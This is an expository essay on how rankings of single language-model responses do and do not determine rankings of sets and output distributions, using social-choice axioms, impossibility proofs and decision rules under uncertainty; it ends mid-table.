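# When Preferences over Single Model Responses Determine Preferences over Sets and Distributions of Responses

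## From judging one response to judging many

Most chat models are trained partly on comparisons between single responses, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Once deployed, a model may answer similar prompts thousands of times for different people, show one person several drafts, or list a dozen suggestions. People can then judge a whole group of responses, and it isn't obvious that a ranking of single responses determines how to rank the groups.

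Economists have studied the general problem, which they call ranking sets of objects, since the 1970s. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) surveys the field and opens with its smallest case, in which someone who prefers x to y ranks the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y}. Six rankings are defensible, depending on what it means to have a set.

### How comparisons become scores

An item judgment is a judgment of which of two single responses to the same prompt is better. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect item judgments, fit a scoring model to them, and train the language model to produce responses that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method partly to economics and philosophy.

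Projects collect preferences in different ways. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an openly released dataset, two different models answered each prompt, and annotators recorded which answer they preferred and how strongly. The project dropped any sample for which at least one annotator had found neither answer valid, and kept the three annotations per task that agreed best with one another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use stored information about their users, participants compared two answers side by side on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

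Ten of those participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the "slightly better" verdicts were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. The theory of ranking sets assumes a fixed and reliable ranking of items, which annotators usually don't provide.

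The standard way to turn such judgments into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response x a score r(x) and assumes that

P(x beats y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. To fit the scores, a developer adjusts them until the recorded judgments are as probable as possible under the formula.

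*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences contain no cycles, one number captures everything that matters about a response, the probability of winning depends only on the difference in scores, and annotators' habits don't create correlations between judgments. Real data often violate these assumptions. Suppose most annotators prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Scores that reproduced all three majorities would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. The fitting procedure still returns scores, and these always give a ranking without cycles, even when the judgments contain one.

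Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, also uses Bradley-Terry, according to Arena's *FAQ*. It scores models rather than responses, so it uses votes on single answers to rank models that can each produce a great many other answers.

### How a model samples its responses

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then typically draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats. The random draw is one reason the same request can produce different answers.

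*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model with a three-word vocabulary continues "The dog chased". The model gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. Taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials yields probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The scores can first be divided by a number called the temperature. The probability of "cat" is then about 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 (the paper rounds this to 0.90) and about 0.50 at a temperature of 2. Lower temperatures make the model repeat its most likely word more often, and higher ones spread its choices out.

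A model's output distribution, which machine-learning researchers also call its policy, gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of twenty tokens.

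Training on preferences changes this distribution as well as the quality of a typical answer. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, tends to make responses less varied. Whether that is a loss depends on how people use the responses, which a comparison of two single answers does not record.

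### Rankings of items and rankings of sets

An item ranking orders single responses from best to worst. It is complete if it compares every two responses, and transitive if x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. Most theorems in the field also assume that no two items are tied, which is a mild simplification when there are few items.

A set ranking orders groups of responses, and a complete one has to cover far more pairs than a complete ranking of single responses. Six responses form 15 pairs, but they also form 63 non-empty sets, which make 1,953 pairs of sets. Nobody collects that many judgments for six responses, which is one reason to derive the set ranking from the item ranking.

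The extension rule is the weakest condition linking preferences over responses to preferences over sets. It requires the one-response set {x} to be at least as good as {y} exactly when x is at least as good as y. It doesn't constrain comparisons involving sets of two or more responses.

Voting theory gave economists a reason to study preferences over sets. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters may hold any preferences and a rule always picks a single winner, voters can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences, unless the rule is a dictatorship or allows only two outcomes. But many voting rules can end in a tie. A voter who considers lying must then compare one set of tied winners with another, and the theorem doesn't cover such comparisons. Gärdenfors in 1976 and Kelly in 1977 proposed principles for making them while working on manipulation. In *Set Preferences*,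 Endriss (2020) credits Kannai and Peleg (1984) with what was probably the first paper to treat the extension of preferences from items to sets as an axiomatic problem in its own right.

The question also arose in matching theory. Colleges admit groups of students, hospitals take groups of interns, and firms hire several workers at once, so a theory of who ends up where needs these institutions' preferences over groups. The notation {x, y} can therefore mean either two students who both attend a college or two tied candidates, one of whom will win without the voter choosing which.

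### Two responses, six rankings

Two responses, x and y, can form the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y}. Barberà and colleagues describe six ways to rank these sets when x is better than y, each with at least one sensible interpretation. In the table, ≻ means "is better than" and ~ means "is exactly as good as".

| Ranking | An interpretation that supports it |
|---|---|
| {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y} | Chance picks one, and either could come up; or both arrive together, and x is welcome while y is not |
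| {x} ≻ {x, y} ~ {y} | Chance picks one, and the judge looks only at the worst case |
| {x} ~ {x, y} ≻ {y} | Chance picks one, and the judge looks only at the best case; or the judge picks, and cares only about the final pick |
| {x, y} ≻ {x} ≻ {y} | The judge picks, and values having a choice; or both arrive together, and both are welcome |
| {x} ≻ {y} ≻ {x, y} | Both arrive together, and both are unwelcome |
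| {x, y} ≻ {x} ~ {y} | Only the amount of choice counts, not the quality of the options |

The last ranking violates the extension rule because it ranks {x} and {y} equally even though x is better. The other five satisfy the rule but place the pair {x, y} in different positions. The pair can come first, last, between {x} and {y}, or level with either one.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the set means. Suppose the set {x, y} means that chance picks x with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, and y otherwise. Suppose also that the judge ranks options by average value, and that x has a higher value, u(x), than y's value, u(y). The pair is then worth p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y), which lies between u(y) and u(x) for every such p. The judge can therefore rank the pair between the two responses without knowing p or how much better x is.

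With three responses, a ranking of single responses no longer settles every comparison between sets. Endriss asks students whether, when a is better than b and b is better than c, they can infer that {b} is better than {a, c}. Suppose a is worth 10, c is worth 0, and each is equally likely, so that {a, c} is worth 5 on average. Then {a, c} is better than {b} if b is worth 4 but worse if b is worth 6, even though the ranking of a, b and c is the same in both cases. Another of Endriss's exercises adds a response d, the worst of all, and compares {a, b, d} with {a, c, d}. Most people would probably favour the set with b, since the sets are otherwise the same, but a judge who looks only at the best and worst members would find no difference.

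### Four readings of a set of responses

Barberà and colleagues sort interpretations by whether only one member of the set materialises and, if so, whether chance or the agent selects it. They write about lotteries, committees and college admissions. The next paragraphs match their categories to the ways people use language models, which is an inference from their work and not a claim they make.

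In the reading closest to the tied election, chance picks one response from a known set, but nobody knows the probabilities. Economists call this complete uncertainty. A person who gets one sampled reply from a chat assistant is roughly in this position. They may have seen what sorts of answers it gives, but they don't know how often it gives each. Barberà and colleagues concede that describing a gamble only by its possible outcomes loses information, but defend the simplification for cases too complex to describe in full. When a language model converts scores to probabilities, every token gets at least a tiny chance. Unless the decoder cuts off unlikely tokens, almost any text is therefore a possible response, and every model has nearly the same set of possible responses. So this reading makes sense for models only if "possible" means something like "likely enough to turn up in practice".

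A developer can often learn more than the user about how likely each response is, by computing the probabilities or by sampling the same prompt many times. The response is still chosen by chance, but the probabilities are known, so the developer ranks output distributions. The same pair {x, y} allows infinitely many distributions, from a model that nearly always gives x to one that nearly always gives y.

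Sometimes an assistant offers several responses and the user picks one, as when it drafts several versions of an email and the user sends one. If only the email sent matters, and the user reliably spots the best draft, a weak extra draft does no harm. It may even help, since Barberà and colleagues point out that people who might change their minds later, or lose one of the options, have reason to prefer the larger set. The simple version of this interpretation ignores the time it takes to read the drafts.

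When a user asks for a list of gift ideas, or of arguments for and against a policy, they receive all the responses, so the value of the list depends on how the responses combine. Two good ideas are usually better than one, but a false medical claim beside a correct one can leave the reader worse off than the correct one alone. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe an aim of this type called Overton pluralism, under which a model should present the whole range of reasonable answers instead of choosing one.

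The same outputs can be judged differently under different readings. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended prompts, collected 50 responses per query from each model and found that many were similar or repetitive. If the common answer is good, this repetition doesn't hurt someone who receives only one response. But it leaves someone choosing among drafts with few distinct options, and it would make most entries in a list redundant.

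Judgments of single responses can also miss properties visible only across many samples. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) gives the example of "a female software engineer" and "a male software engineer". Neither is the better response, but a person may well care about the mix a model produces over a hundred requests. If both responses get the same score, every mix of them has the same average score, so the average cannot reflect that preference.

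*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) defines distributional alignment as matching a model's output distribution as closely as possible to a reference distribution, usually a human one. For example, if 53.8% of survey respondents call education spending a top priority, the model should give that answer about 53.8% of the time. Sets of responses matter here because, as *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out, a distribution is a property of many draws, while standard post-training rewards score each response on its own.

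Four kinds of evidence help establish to what extent preferences over single responses determine preferences over sets and distributions. Proofs show which principles for ranking sets are compatible, such as dominance (adding a response better than everything in a set improves it) and independence (adding the same new response to two sets does not reverse their order). Computer searches check many combinations of these principles. Choice experiments record which sets people prefer, and measurements on trained models show how the output distribution changes when developers train on judgments of single responses.

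## Proofs that two plausible principles conflict

Dominance and independence both look hard to dispute when a response is drawn from a set with unknown probabilities. Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, proved that no complete and transitive set ranking obeys both principles when there are six or more responses to rank. The proof is short, and its steps show where each assumption is used.

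### The four axioms

Each of the two principles has a variant that is also used below. In the table, A and B are non-empty sets of responses, A ∪ {x} is the set A with x added, and ≽ means "is at least as good as".

| Axiom | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | If x is better than every member of A, then A ∪ {x} ≻ A. If x is worse than every member of A, then A ≻ A ∪ {x}. | A new best response improves a set, and a new worst response worsens it |
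| Simple dominance | If x is better than y, then {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y}. | The better response alone beats the pair, and the pair beats the worse one alone |
| Independence | If A ≻ B and x is in neither set, then A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. | Adding the same response to both sets may produce a tie but not a reversal |
| Strict independence | If A ≻ B and x is in neither set, then A ∪ {x} ≻ B ∪ {x}. | Adding the same response to both sets keeps the strict preference |

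Kannai and Peleg imagine a possibly random device that picks one member from any set. They read A ≽ B as a preference for having the device pick from A rather than B, whichever reasonable device is used. Dominance fits this reading well, because the average value rises when a new best response joins a set and the old responses keep their relative chances. Gravel, Marchant and Sen (2016), in *Conditional Expected Utility Criteria for Decision Making under Ignorance or Objective Ambiguity*, compare this to a class average, which rises only if a new student's grade is above it. Simple dominance has even stronger support, since it holds for average values whatever the probabilities are.

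The case for independence is that the new response, x, is added to both sets. If the device picks x, it makes no difference which set the judge chose. If it picks something else, the judge is comparing A with B, as before. *The Complexity of Avoiding Impossibility Results* (Maly, 2022) gives the example of a tied vote that an unknown chairman will settle, where any of the tied candidates could matter but nobody can say how much. Independence still allows adding x to turn a preference for A over B into a tie. Strict independence forbids that too, on the view that a real advantage of A over B shouldn't vanish because both sets gained the same response.

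### Only the best and worst members count

If a transitive ranking satisfies both dominance and independence, every set is exactly as good as the pair of its best and worst members.

Take four responses, a, b, c and d, from best to worst. Dominance gives {a} ≻ {a, b} ≻ {a, b, c}, because each addition is worse than everything before it. By transitivity, {a} ≻ {a, b, c}. Now add d to both sides. Independence gives

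{a, d} ≽ {a, b, c, d}.

Then start from the bottom. Dominance gives {b, c, d} ≻ {c, d} ≻ {d}, because each addition is now better than everything before it, and so {b, c, d} ≻ {d}. Adding a to both sides gives

{a, b, c, d} ≽ {a, d}.

Each set is at least as good as the other, so they tie. For a larger set, the proof only needs more steps of dominance at the start, and sets of one or two responses tie with themselves. The argument does not assume that the ranking is complete. Barberà and colleagues also give a version that assumes only simple dominance. It proves the result for sets of three, then extends it to larger sets one size at a time.

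Suppose a set contains a hundred responses to a medical question, of which one is excellent, one is dangerous, and 98 are nearly as good as the excellent one. A second set contains the same excellent and dangerous responses, along with 98 that are nearly as bad as the dangerous one. Both sets tie with the pair {excellent, dangerous}, so by transitivity they tie with each other. Endriss's sets {a, b, d} and {a, c, d} also tie. The two axioms allow only a judge who looks at nothing but the best and worst responses in each set. In *On Some Axioms for Ranking Sets of Alternatives*, Barbera, Barrett and Pattanaik describe their own two axioms as fairly mild and this consequence as restrictive.

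The axioms sometimes rank what looks like the worse set higher. In the lecture slides *Decision under complete uncertainty*, Marchant compares a choice that yields either $1 or $1,000,000 with one that yields either nothing or some whole number of dollars from 900,000 to 900,999. The first choice has slightly higher best and worst outcomes, so the axioms rank it higher. But if all outcomes are equally likely, its average is about $500,000 and the other's is about $900,000. Gravel and colleagues make the same objection by comparing $1 or $1,000,000 with any whole number of dollars from 0 to 999,999. Their example is weaker because the two averages differ by only a dollar when all outcomes are equally likely.

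### The six-response theorem

Kannai and Peleg showed that with six responses, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets satisfies both dominance and independence. Let a, b, c, d, e and f run from best to worst, and suppose such a ranking exists. The proof compares {c}, which guarantees a fairly good response, with {b, e}, which could give a better or worse one.

1. Suppose {c} ≻ {b, e}. Adding f to both sides gives {c, f} ≽ {b, e, f}, by independence.
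2. By the best-and-worst lemma, {c, f} ties with {c, d, e, f}, and {b, e, f} ties with {b, c, d, e, f}. So {c, d, e, f} ≽ {b, c, d, e, f}. But b is better than c, d, e and f, so dominance requires {b, c, d, e, f} ≻ {c, d, e, f}. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.
3. Because the ranking is complete, it follows that {b, e} ≽ {c}. Dominance gives {c} ≻ {c, d} ≻ {d}, and so {b, e} ≻ {d}.
4. Adding a to both sides gives {a, b, e} ≽ {a, d}, by independence.
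5. By the lemma, {a, b, e} ties with {a, b, c, d, e}, and {a, d} ties with {a, b, c, d}. So {a, b, c, d, e} ≽ {a, b, c, d}. But e is worse than a, b, c and d, so dominance requires the opposite, and no such ranking exists.

Adding an extreme response to both sets makes one half of the gamble irrelevant to the comparison. When the terrible response f is in both sets, the risk of getting e no longer counts against {b, e}, and the only difference that still matters is that b is better than c. Adding the excellent response a instead means that the hope of getting b no longer counts in favour of {b, e}, which leaves only the fact that e is worse than d.

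With only five responses, a to e, the same reasoning gives a tie between {b, d} and {c}, not a contradiction. Adding e rules out {c} ≻ {b, d}, and adding a rules out {b, d} ≻ {c}. Independence applies only to strict preferences, so nothing further follows from the tie. With six responses, {b, e} would have to tie with both {c} and {d}, which is impossible because c is better than d. Barberà and colleagues credit Bandyopadhyay (1988) with showing that suitable rankings exist for up to five responses. Marchant's slides derive a contradiction with five, but they use a stronger independence axiom that also applies to ties.

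The contradiction remains when there are more than six responses. A ranking of all the sets that a thousand responses can form, for example, includes a ranking of the sets that any six of them can form, which is enough to produce the contradiction. Kannai and Peleg point out that it also remains when some responses are equally good, as long as there are six of which no two are equally good.

### What survives without completeness

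The proof uses completeness only in step 3, to get from "{c} is not better than {b, e}" to "{b, e} is at least as good as {c}". If the ranking may leave some pairs of sets unranked, there is no contradiction. Kannai and Peleg give an example of such a ranking, in which A ≽ B exactly when the best member of A is at least as good as the best member of B and the worst member of A is at least as good as the worst of B.

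This ranking satisfies dominance because adding a new best response improves the best member and leaves the worst unchanged, while adding a new worst response lowers the worst member and leaves the best unchanged. It satisfies independence because adding x to both sets can turn an advantage at either end into a tie but cannot reverse it. Maly adds that it is the smallest such ranking, meaning that any transitive ranking of all non-empty sets that satisfies both axioms must include all of its "at least as good as" comparisons.

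Of the 1,953 pairs of sets that can be formed from six responses, the best-and-worst ranking strictly orders 1,359, ties 198 and leaves 396 unranked. A pair is unranked when one set's best response is better and its worst response is worse than the other's. For language models, the ranking would therefore not compare a model that reliably gives a middling answer with one that gives either a brilliant or a poor one, which is often the comparison a developer cares about.

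### Three responses with strict independence

Dropping completeness doesn't remove the conflict if independence is strict. Barberà and Pattanaik proved this in *Extending an order on a set to the power set* (1984), with a two-line proof that needs only three responses. Let a be better than b and b better than c.

Simple dominance gives {a} ≻ {a, b}. Adding c to both sides gives {a, c} ≻ {a, b, c}.

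Simple dominance also gives {b, c} ≻ {c}. Adding a to both sides gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}.

Each set is now strictly better than the other, which is impossible. The proof needs neither completeness nor transitivity, since it never chains two comparisons. The proof of the lemma uses the same argument, but there the two results were weak preferences, so both could hold as a tie. The best-and-worst ranking, which is incomplete, therefore violates strict independence, because it ranks {a} above {a, b} but {a, c} equal to {a, b, c}.

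The same paper also shows that ordinary independence is compatible with a weaker form of dominance. This weaker condition requires A to beat B only when every member of A is at least as good as every member of B, and at least one is better than some member of B. For any finite number of responses, some complete and transitive ranking satisfies both this condition and independence. One such ranking compares the worst members and, if these are the same, puts any set of two or more above the single response. It gives {a} ≻ {a, b} ≻ {b}, as simple dominance requires. But it also ties {a, b, c} with {b, c}, so adding an excellent response to a set of two doesn't raise the set's rank.

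Denicolo' (1994), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Extending Orders*, derived a related contradiction using the requirement that {x, z} rank above {y, z} whenever x ranks above y, which is strict independence applied to single responses.

### Four responses with neutrality

Neutrality requires a set ranking to depend only on the relative positions of responses in the item ranking. If {a, d} beats {c}, for example, then {b, d} must also beat {c}, because each pair has one response above c and one below it. Barberà and colleagues show that adding neutrality to dominance and independence produces a contradiction with only four responses.

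The proof compares {a, d} with {b}. If {a, d} ≽ {b}, then {a, d} ≻ {c}, and by neutrality {b, d} ≻ {c}. Adding a and applying the lemma gives {a, b, c, d} ≽ {a, b, c}, against dominance. If instead {b} ≻ {a, d}, then by neutrality {b} ≻ {a, c}. Adding d and applying the lemma gives {b, c, d} ≽ {a, b, c, d}, again against dominance. Three responses do allow a ranking that satisfies all three axioms:

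{a} ≻ {a, b} ≻ {a, c} ~ {b} ~ {a, b, c} ≻ {b, c} ≻ {c}.

Neutrality is natural if only the ranking of the items is known. A judge who also knows how much better a is than b has good reason to reject neutrality, since {a, d} may be worth more than c even if {b, d} is not. Bradley-Terry scores are meant to provide some of this information about how much better one item is than another.

| Result | Responses needed | Axioms | Other assumptions about the set ranking |
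|---|---|---|---|
| Best-and-worst lemma | Any number | Dominance, independence | Transitive |
| Kannai and Peleg's theorem | 6 | Dominance, independence | Transitive and complete |
| Barberà and Pattanaik's theorem | 3 | Simple dominance, strict independence | None |
| Neutrality variant | 4 | Dominance, independence, neutrality | Transitive and complete |

Barberà and colleagues note that the lemma needs slightly less than the table says, since it is enough for strict preferences to be transitive.

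### What an impossibility proof settles

These theorems apply to any complete and transitive ranking of sets, including the rankings produced by set-level rewards, which give a whole group of responses one score. If a developer writes a function that scores every set that can be formed from six responses of different quality, the function must violate dominance or independence somewhere, however it was designed or trained. This follows directly from Kannai and Peleg's theorem, although neither they nor the other economists state it.

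The theorem assumes that the ranking covers every non-empty set, and the contradiction can disappear if some sets are left out. For example, it doesn't arise for a developer who only compares groups of eight distinct responses with each other, because dominance only compares a set with a larger one. The theorem also doesn't apply where its axioms are unreasonable. If a user receives all the responses in a list, they may well welcome another suggestion even if it is worse than the rest, in which case dominance is the wrong condition.

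A proof of this kind also does not show which axiom to give up, or how badly a particular rule has to break one. A rule violates an axiom whether it fails on one unusual pair of sets or on half of all pairs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) measures the size of the conflict in a related problem, how to combine rankings of responses from annotators who disagree. It loosens a simple reward model by a separate allowance for each response, and uses the smallest allowance that satisfies the axioms to measure how far the annotators' preferences are from anything the simple model could express.

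Published proofs in this field can also be wrong. Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, recount that Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu claimed in 2000 that a group of axioms was consistent. Arlegi corrected the mistake in 2003, and Geist and Endriss then found by computer that no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all of those axioms. Kannai and Peleg's argument is short enough to check by hand.

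### Totals and averages

Dominance rules out ranking sets by total goodness, and independence rules out ranking them by average goodness. This observation, which Kannai and Peleg attribute to Peter Fishburn, explains much of the conflict.

Ranking by totals means giving each response a value and comparing sets by the sum of their values. This satisfies even strict independence, because adding x to two sets changes both sums by the same amount. But it can't satisfy dominance with three responses, where a is better than b and b is better than c. Dominance would require b to have a positive value, because adding it to {c} must improve the set, and also a negative value, because adding it to {a} must worsen the set.

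Averages have the opposite problem. They satisfy dominance, since adding a new best response raises the average and adding a new worst response lowers it. But adding the same response to two sets can reverse their order. If the responses in each set are equally likely, a set with one response worth 60 averages 60 and ranks above a set with responses worth 100 and 10, which averages 55. Adding a worthless response to both sets changes the averages to 30 and about 37. The order reverses because the worthless response makes up half of the smaller set but only a third of the larger one.

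Maly sees a tension between the reasons people give for the two axioms, since dominance suits cases where the average matters and independence suits bundles whose values add up. Someone might conclude that the theorem only records the clash between sums and averages, but it goes further than that. Ranking sets by their worst member uses neither a sum nor an average, and as Kannai and Peleg stress, the two axioms exclude that rule as well. (It fails dominance, because a new best response leaves the worst member where it was.)

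### Is independence reasonable for model responses?

People question independence rather than dominance. Marchant argues in slides that dominance is inescapable, because every rule considered up to that point satisfies a version of it, and concludes that independence must be too strong. Economists debate independence for uncertain choices in general, so the claims below about language models are inferences from their arguments.

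The best argument in favour is that when the judge knows nothing about the probabilities, the number of responses in a set is no guide to how likely the good ones are. Barberà and colleagues warn against attaching weight to a count that may only reflect an arbitrary way of dividing up the possibilities. Such divisions are common in text, since a model can phrase one good answer in 98 different ways. Marchant gives an example of how counting them can go wrong. With equal weights, {1, 100} has an average of 50.5 and loses to {60, 80}, which has an average of 70. If 99, 100 and 101 replace the 100, the average rises to 75.25 and the set wins, although hardly anything has changed. If those three values belonged to three wordings of one excellent answer, a model would gain from rephrasing itself. A ranking by best and worst members would barely change, since the worst is still 1 and the best rises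 only from 100 to 101.

Arrow and Hurwicz reached a similar conclusion from different axioms, in a framework where each option has an outcome in every possible state of the world. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports their theorem that, under some regularity conditions, four axioms make the choice depend only on each option's worst and best outcomes. One of these axioms rules out treating all states as equally likely. Two separate sets of axioms therefore lead to a focus on the best and worst outcomes, which suggests that the result isn't peculiar to Kannai and Peleg's axioms.

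The case against independence is that a model's responses have probabilities, so adding a new response makes the others less likely in total. The argument from "x is common to both sets" depends on x being equally likely in both. Suppose one model always gives an answer worth 60, and another gives answers worth 100 and 10 equally often. If both start giving a worthless answer in one reply out of four, their averages fall from 60 and 55 to 45 and about 41, and the order stays the same. If the worthless answer instead replaces half of the first model's replies and a third of the second's, the order reverses, as in the example above. A set lists the possible responses without their probabilities, so independence for sets treats these cases the same way.

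Expected-utility theory also has an independence axiom, but it avoids this difficulty because it applies when the same addition is mixed into both distributions in the same proportion. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) assumes this axiom for preferences over language models' output distributions. Accepting independence for distributions gives no reason to accept the independence axiom for sets.

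Marchant's slides keep the set version only for sets of equal size. If the responses within each set are equally likely, adding a new response to both sets then takes the same share of probability from each. Gravel and colleagues drop the set version and score a set by a weighted average, Σp(x)u(x) / Σp(x), where u(x) is the value of x and p(x) is a positive number for how plausible x is. This score satisfies dominance, and the weights can be set so that 98 paraphrases together count for no more than one answer. But an item ranking contains neither the weights nor the values.

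How reasonable independence is therefore depends on how much the judge knows. If the judge knows only which responses are possible, the tie between the set with 98 good responses and the set with 98 poor ones is strange but defensible, because the dangerous response might come up nearly every time in either set. Few users of a model know so little, and its developer never does. If the hundred responses are about equally likely, a single sampled reply is enough to identify the set 98 times out of 100.

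## Proofs about attitudes to uncertainty

A judge who doesn't know the probabilities needs both a ranking of single responses and an attitude to uncertainty to rank sets of responses. The ranking of single responses doesn't determine how much risk of a worse answer the judge would accept for a chance of a better one.

Economists have stated several such attitudes as axioms and derived the set ranking that follows from each. In the examples below, larger numbers stand for better responses. Except where the numbers serve as utilities, they give only the order, so 5 is better than 4 but not by any particular amount.

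### Aversion, appeal and monotonicity

Simple uncertainty aversion means preferring a guaranteed response to a set containing one better and one worse response. Uncertainty appeal is the opposite preference. Economists usually pair these axioms with two monotonicity conditions, which concern replacing one member of a pair with a better response. In the table, x is better than y, and y is better than z.

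| Axiom | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple uncertainty aversion | {y} ≻ {x, z} | {3} ≻ {5, 1} |
| Simple uncertainty appeal | {x, z} ≻ {y} | {5, 1} ≻ {3} |
| Simple top monotonicity | {x, z} ≻ {y, z} | {5, 1} ≻ {3, 1} |
| Simple bottom monotonicity | {x, y} ≻ {x, z} | {5, 3} ≻ {5, 1} |

The monotonicity conditions are hard to dispute, though a judge who considers only the worst case violates the top condition by ranking {5, 1} and {3, 1} equally. Aversion and appeal are much stronger than they look, because they apply to every response between the two extremes. If a hundred responses run from 1 to 100, aversion requires ranking {2} above {100, 1}, and appeal requires ranking {100, 1} above {99}. Many sensible people would reject both requirements, since they would prefer {100, 1} to {2} but {99} to {100, 1}.

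### Rules that need only the item ranking

Given two sets of responses, a judge using the minmax rule prefers the one whose worst response is better. If the worst responses are the same, the judge compares the best ones, and if those are also the same, the sets tie. The maxmin rule compares the best responses first and uses the worst to break ties. The names are easy to confuse with maximin, which compares only the worst responses, and maximax, which compares only the best.

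A judge using leximin also starts by comparing the worst response in each set. If these are the same, the judge removes that response from both sets and compares the worst of what remains, continuing until a difference appears. If one set runs out first, the judge prefers the other. A judge using leximax works down from the best responses in the same way, but prefers the set that runs out first, because the other has only worse responses left.

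The striking-out procedure has the odd consequence that, under leximin, adding a response makes a set worse unless the response is a new best. For example, {5, 1} beats {5, 4, 1}, because after the judge strikes out 1 from both sets, the worst remaining response is 5 in the first and 4 in the second. Under leximax, adding a response improves a set unless the response is a new worst. A model that gains a second good answer would therefore fall in the leximin ranking but rise in the leximax ranking.

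Pattanaik and Peleg characterised leximin and leximax in 1984, as Barberà and colleagues report. With at least four responses, leximin is the only transitive ranking that satisfies dominance, neutrality, bottom independence and disjoint independence. Bottom independence is strict independence restricted to additions that are worse than everything in both sets. Disjoint independence requires that adding the same new response to two sets with no response in common never changes whether one ranks above the other. The characterisation of leximax replaces bottom independence with top independence, which covers additions that are better than everything in both sets. Neither proof assumes completeness, which follows from the other axioms.

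Leximin itself violates top independence. It ranks {4, 1} above {1}, but when 5 is added to both sets, it ranks {5, 1} above {5, 4, 1}.

Nitzan and Pattanaik derived median-based rules in a proof also from 1984. Under these rules, a set with an odd number of responses ties with its middle response, and a set with an even number ties with the set of its two middle responses. The main axiom, odd-numbered duality, says that reversing the ranking of responses must reverse the ranking of any two sets of odd size. Suppose {6, 5, 4} beats {5}. Duality then implies that {2} beats {3, 2, 1}. But a neutrality condition for sets of odd size implies that {3, 2, 1} beats {2}, because these responses have the same relative positions as those in the first comparison. Supposing that {5} beats {6, 5, 4} leads to a similar contradiction, so the two sets tie.

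The proof needs the extension rule, at least six responses and two more conditions. The first condition requires that adding the same new best and new worst responses to two sets doesn't change their order. This extends the tie from sets of three to larger sets of odd size. The second condition covers sets of even size, and Geist and Endriss remark that it has little intuitive support. Even with both conditions, the axioms don't determine how to rank pairs. The middle of {5, 1} is {5, 1} itself, so two median-based rules can disagree about whether {5, 1} ranks above {3}.

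A proof can also start from the judge's procedure. Arlegi's *Rational Evaluation of Actions Under Complete Uncertainty* describes a man who judges a set by its worst outcome when it has an even number of members and by its best when the number is odd. He judges {3, 2, 1} by 3 but {3, 2} by 2, although 3 is still there. Arlegi excludes such behaviour by requiring that the outcome a judge considers first in a set also come first in every subset that contains that outcome.

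This condition greatly restricts judges who consider only one response per set. Suppose such a judge always prefers {x} to {x, y} when x is better than y, but evaluates some larger set by a response a rather than by its worst response, w. Since the judge prefers {a} to {a, w}, they must evaluate {a, w} by w. But a came first in the larger set, so it must also come first in {a, w}, which is a contradiction. The judge must therefore always use the worst response, which is maximin. A judge who is always indifferent between {x} and {x, y} when x is better than y must use maximax.

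### Uniform expected utility

The rules above use only the order of the responses. Uniform expected utility scores a set by the plain average of its responses' numerical values, or utilities, which is Gravel and colleagues' weighted average with all the weights equal. Vrijdags, in *Min and Max induced rankings*, describes this as acting as if all outcomes in a set were equally probable. Sen, Marchant and Gravel (2014), in *Uniform expected utility criteria for decision making under ignorance or objective ambiguity*, studied the rule axiomatically. Two axioms do most of the work:

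- Averaging: if A and B have no response in common, then A ≽ B exactly when A ≽ A ∪ B, and exactly when A ∪ B ≽ B.
- Restricted Independence: if A and B have the same number of responses, and C shares none with either, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ C.

Averages satisfy the first axiom because the average of a combined set lies between the averages of its parts. The second axiom avoids the reversals described earlier because both sets stay equal in size. Deriving the rule from the axioms also requires technical conditions that make it possible to construct utilities from comparisons of sets. For example, a judge who prefers {3} to {5, 1} must assign 3 a utility above the average of the utilities of 1 and 5. The utilities therefore come from judgments about sets, which an item ranking doesn't contain.

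The Hurwicz rule also needs numerical values, but only for the worst and best outcomes. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) defines the rule's score as α times the worst value plus (1 − α) times the best, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures caution.

The next table compares the rules on the same three sets.

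| Rule | Verdict on {5, 1}, {3} and {5, 4, 1} | Needs utilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Minmax | {3} ≻ {5, 1} ~ {5, 4, 1} | No |
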